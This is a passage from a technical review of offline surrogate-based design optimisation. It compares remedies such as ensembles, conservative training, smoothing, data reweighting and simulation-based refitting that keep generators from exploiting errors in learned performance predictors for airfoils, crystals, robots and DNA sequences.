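Another option is to give no reward at all where the reference data are too sparse. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) does this when training a generator to produce stable crystals. It measures stability by comparing a crystal's energy with those of known competing materials, and the reward grows without limit as the energy falls below theirs. If few competitors are known, a crystal can look far more stable than it is.

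The study also needed a more specific rule that penalises every crystal made of a single element. In a run without this rule, the generator exploited the reward by producing such crystals. The comparison measures the effect of the single-element rule, not of withholding rewards, but it illustrates why one general test of familiarity may not be enough.

*Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) restricts the optimiser to wings within a preset distance of their 20 nearest neighbours among the training designs. It also estimates the surrogate's error separately, to account for errors that distance cannot detect, and uses 60 further simulations to check whether the two safeguards together were strict enough.

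This distance depends only on the surrogate's training data, unlike a discriminator's output. Both it and the parameter limits used for the bicycle frames suit designs with a few meaningful parameters better than airfoils described by 384 coordinates.

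## Is it better to repair the surrogate than to weight its predictions?

Repair is usually the better choice for designs that look real but perform worse than the surrogate predicts, because D(x) cannot show which of these predictions are too high. Weighting makes more sense for the badly formed shapes of early training, where it adds almost no computation and most repairs help little. The most dependable repair is to simulate some of the generator's own designs and retrain the surrogate on the results, because this adds information about the kinds of designs the generator produces, while most other repairs only use existing data differently. The evidence is indirect, since most of the experiments adjust designs without a generator and none includes PaDGAN.

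A repaired surrogate doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* describes a class of convex functions, with values between 0 and 1, that are easy to minimise and easy to learn accurately on average. But no method can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum unless the number of samples grows faster than any polynomial in the number of dimensions. The paper also proves that gradient descent on a convex function succeeds if the learned gradients are accurate along its path. For a generator, the equivalent path is the series of designs it produces during training.

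### Uncertainty weighting

In the PaDGAN paper, Chen and Ahmed suggested giving predicted quality less weight where the surrogate is uncertain, but left this to future work. One way to measure uncertainty is to train an *ensemble*, a group of surrogates with different random starting parameters, and compare their predictions. If m(x) is the average prediction and s(x) the standard deviation, the quality loss can use

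$$q(x)=m(x)-\kappa\,s(x)$$

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 2, a design with an average prediction of 0.8 scores 0.76 if s is 0.02, but only 0.2 if s is 0.3.

Under a linear quality loss, the slope is ∇m − κ∇s, which favours regions where the surrogates agree. The DPP loss divides this slope by q, which can make it steeper where the predictions are uncertain. At m = 0.5 and s = 0.2, for example, q is 0.1, so the slope is five times steeper than if the loss divided by m. If q falls below zero, its logarithm is undefined. Multiplying m by e^(−κs) avoids both problems, because log q is then log m − κs. Like the realism weight, this adds a separate term without weakening the surrogate's own slope.

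Uncertainty weighting is better when the surrogate is unreliable on some kinds of realistic design. In the molecule dataset described earlier, D could be the same for molecules with and without rings, but surrogates trained on few molecules with rings would probably give more varied predictions for them.

Agreement can mislead, though. If e_k is the error of surrogate k at some design, the average squared error of K surrogates is

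$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}e_k^2=\bar e^{\,2}+s^2$$

where ē is their average error. Comparing the predictions reveals only s. Surrogates with the same data, architecture and training method tend to extrapolate in the same way, and their shared error goes into ē.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, true quality is x − x² and the surrogates are straight lines. If we fit each line to its own random sample of 20 designs between 0 and 0.5, the predictions at x = 1.5 have a standard deviation of about 0.05, but their shared error is about 1.54. Subtracting a penalty of two standard deviations lowers the prediction from 0.79 to about 0.7, while the true value is −0.75. Optimisation makes this worse by favouring designs that all the surrogates overestimate, since the penalty there is small. *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2020) also warns that uncertainty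 estimates become unreliable beyond the training data.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested ensembles in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. They ran gradient ascent on seven tasks from Design-Bench, a standard collection of offline optimisation problems, and recorded the best true score among 128 proposed designs. The scaled scores averaged 0.750 with one surrogate, 0.829 with the lowest prediction in an ensemble and 0.852 with the ensemble's average prediction. Using the lowest prediction crudely penalises disagreement between the ensemble's members, but averaging did at least as well, so most of the gain probably came from cancelling random errors.

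Neither ensemble was enough on the hardest tasks. In choosing the body shape of a simulated robot called Ant, the better ensemble scored 0.479, below the 0.565 of the best design in the dataset. An ensemble's computation also grows in proportion to the number of surrogates.

### Conservative training

The main method that Trabucco and colleagues propose lowers the surrogate's predictions at designs that a search would be likely to exploit. To find such designs, it starts from designs in the dataset and takes 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate. If μ stands for the designs it reaches, training minimises

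$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{data}\big[(q'(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[q'(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{data}[q'(x)]\Big)$$

The first term is the usual fit to known performances y. The second lowers predictions at μ and raises them on the dataset, and the raising keeps the surrogate from underestimating everything. A source critic also learns to make the difference in brackets as negative as possible, so conservative training in effect builds a critic into the surrogate.

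For the straight-line surrogate, with 50 steps of size 0.05, we calculate that the slope becomes 0.5/(1 + 120α). At α = 0.1, the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.04 and the prediction at x = 1.5 falls from 0.79 to 0.21, so the search gains little by leaving the data. However, the largest error on the data rises from 0.04 to 0.16, because a line can't fit the data and also turn down beyond them. A neural network is flexible enough to do both, but too large an α will still keep the search from leaving the dataset at all.

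Choosing α without new simulations is difficult, so Trabucco and colleagues set a limit on the bracketed difference and adjusted α during training to meet it. They used one limit for all continuous tasks and another for all discrete ones.

Conservative training averaged 0.985 on the seven tasks, compared with 0.852 for the next best method. More than half of its lead over plain gradient ascent came from one task, choosing the 5,126 parameters of a controller for a simulated hopping robot.

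Trabucco and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough α, predictions at the designs the ascent reaches are on average no higher than the true values. The final search uses the same 50 steps so that it stays where the surrogate is conservative. A generator is harder to protect because it starts from noise and makes thousands of updates. The method could be extended by using each new batch of generated designs as μ and continuing to update the surrogate. This would lower predictions for the designs the generator currently produces, but it would also keep changing the quality loss, which could make training less stable.

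The method suits realistic-looking designs that the surrogate overestimates, because it can lower those predictions directly whatever the value of D. However, it takes 50 steps of ascent for every update of the surrogate. Yao and colleagues point out that it also requires access to the surrogate's parameters, which is not always feasible. The realism weight, by contrast, works with a ready-made surrogate.

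### Smoother surrogates

Other methods try to remove abrupt changes in the surrogate's predictions. Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021), in *RoMA*, first train the surrogate on designs with small random noise added. At each update, they also shift the network's parameters slightly in the direction that increases the error most, and train it to fit well despite the shift. Then, before each step of the search, they adjust the parameters to minimise

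$$\|\nabla_x q'_\theta(x_t)\|+\alpha\big(q'_\theta(x_t)-q'_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_t)\big)^2$$

The first part flattens the prediction around the current design x_t, and the second discourages changes to the predicted value itself.

Averaging over the added noise, with standard deviation σ, multiplies a ripple sin(ωx) by e^(−σ²ω²/2). With σ = 0.003, the earlier ripple of 0.01 sin(1000x) shrinks to about 1% of its size, but a straight line is unchanged. Smoothing can therefore make a surrogate's slopes more reliable near the data, where D may be high, without correcting a false trend farther away. It can also blur real features. Trabucco and colleagues warn that it may fail when the true function is not smooth, as with a bicycle frame that loses its stiffness because of one small break.

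*RoMA* was compared with other methods on six Design-Bench tasks, with scores scaled so that the best design in each dataset scores 1. The best of 128 designs averaged 1.705 for *RoMA*, 1.589 for conservative training and 1.237 for plain gradient ascent. The median design matters more for a generator, and it averaged 1.103 with *RoMA* and 0.862 with plain ascent. No other method in the median comparison exceeded 1, but that comparison left out conservative training. The noisy training would transfer easily to a surrogate for a GAN, but the later adjustment would add a small optimisation problem to every generator update.

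*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* penalises a different slope: how fast the average prediction on the dataset, h, changes with the network's parameters ω. If the parameters can shift by at most ρ, the largest change in h is roughly

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\big|h(\omega+\delta)-h(\omega)\big|\approx\rho\,\|\nabla_\omega h(\omega)\|$$

Training tries to keep this below a set limit. The argument is that if some nearby parameters reproduce the true function, and give almost the same predictions as the current ones, the surrogate must already be close to the truth. But such parameters may not exist. For example, no straight line reproduces x − x². Also, because the penalty applies to the average prediction, large changes at individual designs can cancel out.

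The study added this penalty to 11 optimisation methods on four tasks. Scores improved in 35 of the 44 cases, by about 0.02 on average and 0.096 at most, and fell slightly in four. Many of the gains are smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The study chose the limit using benchmark scores, so gains on a new problem could be smaller. The penalty needs about three gradient computations per surrogate update instead of one.

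### How these repairs compare in recent tests

The same 2025 study compares all these methods. The table shows the best true score among 128 designs, averaged over 16 runs, before and after adding the gradient penalty.

| Surrogate | Ant robot | DNA, 8 bases | DNA, 10 bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, no repair | 0.303 → 0.320 | 0.980 → 0.985 | 0.651 → 0.653 |
| Ensemble average | 0.376 → 0.435 | 0.985 → 0.987 | 0.649 → 0.662 |
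| Lowest in ensemble | 0.385 → 0.468 | 0.980 → 0.986 | 0.681 → 0.705 |
| *RoMA* | 0.569 → 0.615 | 0.665 → 0.665 | 0.550 → 0.553 |
| Conservative training | 0.897 → 0.901 | 0.955 → 0.952 | 0.645 → 0.638 |

Conservative training made a large difference on the robot task but brought no worthwhile improvement on the DNA task, where plain ascent already did well. The DNA task has only 65,536 possible eight-base sequences, so a search has limited room to move away from the data. An airfoil generator is probably more like the robot task, because its designs are continuous and high-dimensional.

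Rankings vary between papers. In tests by Yu, Ahn and colleagues, their method scored 468.5 on Ant in unscaled units, compared with 378.8 for conservative training, but the 2025 study found conservative training ahead by a wide margin. That study also left three Design-Bench tasks out of its main comparison because their scoring functions are noisy or inaccurate. One of these was the hopping-robot task that had contributed so much to conservative training's lead.

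Newer methods have moved away from repairing the surrogate alone. In April 2026, *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* used conservative training as one of nine baselines, alongside surrogates trained to rank designs or to match gradients. In September 2026, *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* reported that its method had the best average rank, 3.1, among 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. The method uses a surrogate gradient that takes uncertainty into account to link designs in the dataset into paths of improving quality, then trains a diffusion model on these paths. Using the same paths in three earlier methods improved their results in almost all cases. This is encouraging for uncertainty weighting, but the result also depends on the diffusion model and on how the method selects its final designs.

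### Reweighting the data the surrogate already has

A surrogate with limited flexibility cannot fit every region equally well. Fannjiang and Listgarten therefore retrain it as the search moves, giving more weight to the training designs that resemble the current candidates. The weight of training design x_i is

$$w_i=\frac{p_g(x_i)}{p_{data}(x_i)}$$

where p_g is the density of the designs that the search is producing. In the straight-line example, suppose the search has reached the right-hand end of the data and only designs between 0.4 and 0.5 count. The fitted slope falls from 0.5 to 0.1, close to the true slopes there, and the prediction at x = 1.5 falls from 0.79 to 0.35. This is still far too high, because no weighting of the existing designs can show what happens at 1.5.

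Fannjiang and Listgarten tested reweighting on superconductors, with six search methods that looked for materials with a high critical temperature. The surrogate's training data imitated the lower-scoring 80% of a real dataset, and a separate model fitted to the whole dataset supplied the "true" values. Reweighting significantly improved the median and maximum critical temperature of the top-ranked designs for all six search methods. With CbAS, a search method that stays near the training data, the median rose from 51.5 to 76.4 kelvin, and the share of top-ranked designs that beat every training label rose from 0.11% to 3.78%.

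Later benchmarks are less favourable to reweighting. In the comparison by Trabucco and colleagues, CbAS averaged 0.699 without reweighting and 0.687 with it. In *RoMA*, the averages were 1.324 without it and 1.286 with it. Both papers took at least some of their baseline figures from earlier work, so the two results may not be independent.

A GAN's discriminator can be used to estimate the weights. The formula for the ideal discriminator gives p_g/p_data = (1 − D)/D, so a real airfoil with D = 0.9 would get a weight of 0.11 and one with D = 0.25 a weight of 3. Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest using a classifier in this way when the density of generated designs is hard to compute. Here D is used to change the surrogate's fit rather than to weight its predictions.

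Reweighting the training data would help mainly late in generator training. Early on, the discriminator separates real and generated designs easily, so almost every real airfoil has a weight near zero and the few exceptions dominate. A low effective sample size, (Σw_i)²/Σw_i², is a sign of this problem. If 1% of 38,802 airfoils share all the weight equally, the surrogate is in effect trained on 388. To limit this, Fannjiang and Listgarten raise each weight to the power 0.2, which brings the weights closer together. Reweighting is better than realism weighting when there are enough data near the generated designs but the surrogate fits them poorly. It helps less when the surrogate is flexible enough to fit every training design closely.

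### Filling sparse regions

In *Range-GAN*, Chen and colleagues generated new aeroplanes after a first round of training and measured their true volume or aspect ratio. They divided the range of measured values into ten equal bins and added the new aeroplanes to the emptier ones, until every bin held the same number or the new aeroplanes ran out. They then retrained the surrogate and the GAN.

| Property | Requests met before | Requests met after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
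|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 58.2% | 76.8% | 18.6 points | 7.6 points |
| Aspect ratio | 67.5% | 75.8% | 19.3 points | 9.0 points |

The standard deviations of success across requested ranges more than halved. The GAN also trained on the new aeroplanes, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from a better surrogate.

Levelling the bins also does not guarantee varied designs, because a bin can fill with near-copies of one aeroplane while other shapes with the same volume remain missing. The procedure cannot reach regions where the generator produces no designs. Chen and colleagues describe the computation as significant, because measuring each aeroplane requires reconstructing its full shape, but they judge that the benefits justify it.

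Realism weighting has no equivalent effect. It can make the generator avoid a sparse region, but that doesn't help an engineer who has requested a design from that region.

### Training on invalid designs

A surrogate could come closer to a simulator's reliability on unrealistic shapes if its training data included such shapes. Chen and Ahmed did not try this, but the shapes would be easy to obtain. An engineer could train a plain GAN, save samples from early in training and simulate them. These should resemble the early samples of a PaDGAN with an escalating schedule. Random lists of 384 coordinates would be much less useful, because the generator's Bézier layer produces only smooth curves.

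XFOIL will fail on many of these shapes. Training the surrogate only on the successful runs, and training a separate classifier to predict which runs fail, is safer than scoring the failures as zero. The bicycle-frame study described earlier had good results from such a classifier.

This repair would be most useful with the DPP loss, where the realism weight does not weaken the surrogate's push on badly formed shapes. Better slopes for those shapes would correct the direction of that push. The repair takes little computation for airfoils, since XFOIL can run 10,000 simulations in about four minutes at its measured speed.

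### Simulating and refitting during training

A more general approach is to pause training at intervals, simulate some of the generator's latest designs, add them to the dataset and retrain the surrogate. This corrects the surrogate along the path the generator takes. Suppose the dataset in the straight-line example has 20 evenly spaced designs between 0 and 0.5. Adding one simulated design at x = 1.5 changes the slope of the line from 0.5 to −0.44, so a search there turns back towards the data. But the slope is then wrong between 0 and 0.5, where true quality rises, so the surrogate also has to be flexible enough to fit the new design without fitting the original ones worse.

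In the closest experiment, which did not use a GAN, Obeed and Jian found that leaving out periodic retraining did far more damage on one benchmark than on another. In a GAN, each refit would change the quality loss abruptly, so small, frequent refits may disrupt the generator's training less than rare, large ones. The surrogate should also keep training on the original data, or its accuracy on ordinary designs may decline.

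Refitting 20 times with 500 new airfoils each time would require 10,000 XFOIL runs, again about four minutes of simulation. With a solver 1,000 times slower, the same plan would take about 70 hours. Engineers with such a solver could run fewer simulations by testing only designs with high predicted quality, where overestimates do the most harm.

The new labels have to come from the simulator. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) study searches that feed a surrogate's predictions back in as if they were measurements. They construct a case with two candidates in which such a search is certain to select the worse one and report it as the better, and all the apparent evidence for that choice comes from the surrogate agreeing with itself.

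### Checking a repaired surrogate

A lower average error does not prove that a repair worked. Ma and Zhao show that a surrogate can account for almost all the variance in performance and still predict the highest performance for the worst candidate. They propose testing the surrogate the way the engineer will use it, by repeatedly generating a pool of designs and simulating only the one with the highest predicted performance. If 59 designs selected this way in a row are acceptable, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%.

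Simulating random designs from the pool would be much less efficient, because a rare overestimate is much more likely to rank first in the surrogate's predictions than to be drawn at random. In 432 surrogate fits on machine-learning design problems, the rank correlation between Ma and Zhao's test and the quality of the search was between 0.80 and 0.94 with 120 rounds of testing. The correlation for R², the usual measure of fit, fell as low as 0.33.

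They also give a condition that makes conservative predictions useful. If the surrogate overestimates at most a fraction p of designs by more than τ, the best-looking of N designs will perform no worse than its prediction minus τ with a probability of at least 1 − Np. With p = 0.1%, that probability is at least 90% for a choice among 100 designs, but there is no guarantee for a choice among 1,000. Any such result applies to one surrogate and one distribution of designs, so it no longer applies when the engineer refits the surrogate or the generator changes.

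### Matching the remedy to the failure

Many of these remedies can work together, because some change the surrogate's predictions and others change how the generator's loss uses them.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses best | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism weight | Unrealistic early samples | Almost none | Cannot identify errors on realistic designs |
| Escalating schedule | Unrealistic early samples | None | Leaves the final objective unchanged |
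| Training on invalid designs | Unrealistic early samples | Simulations before training | Failed runs give no performance value |
| Uncertainty weighting | Overestimated realistic-looking samples | Several surrogates | Misses errors that the surrogates share |
| Conservative training | Overestimated realistic-looking samples | 50 ascent steps per surrogate update | Protects only designs the ascent can reach |
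| Smoothing | Overestimated realistic-looking samples, if ripples cause the error | Noisy training, plus any adjustment during the search | Leaves false trends in place |
| Parameter-gradient penalty | Overestimated realistic-looking samples | About three gradients per surrogate update | Usually small gains |
| Data reweighting | Overestimated realistic-looking samples, if data are plentiful nearby | Repeated retraining | Reduces the effective amount of data |
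| Filling sparse regions | Sparse data | Simulations and a second round of training | Balances performance values but not shapes |
| Simulating and refitting | Overestimated realistic-looking samples and sparse data | Simulations throughout training | Changes the quality loss as the generator trains |
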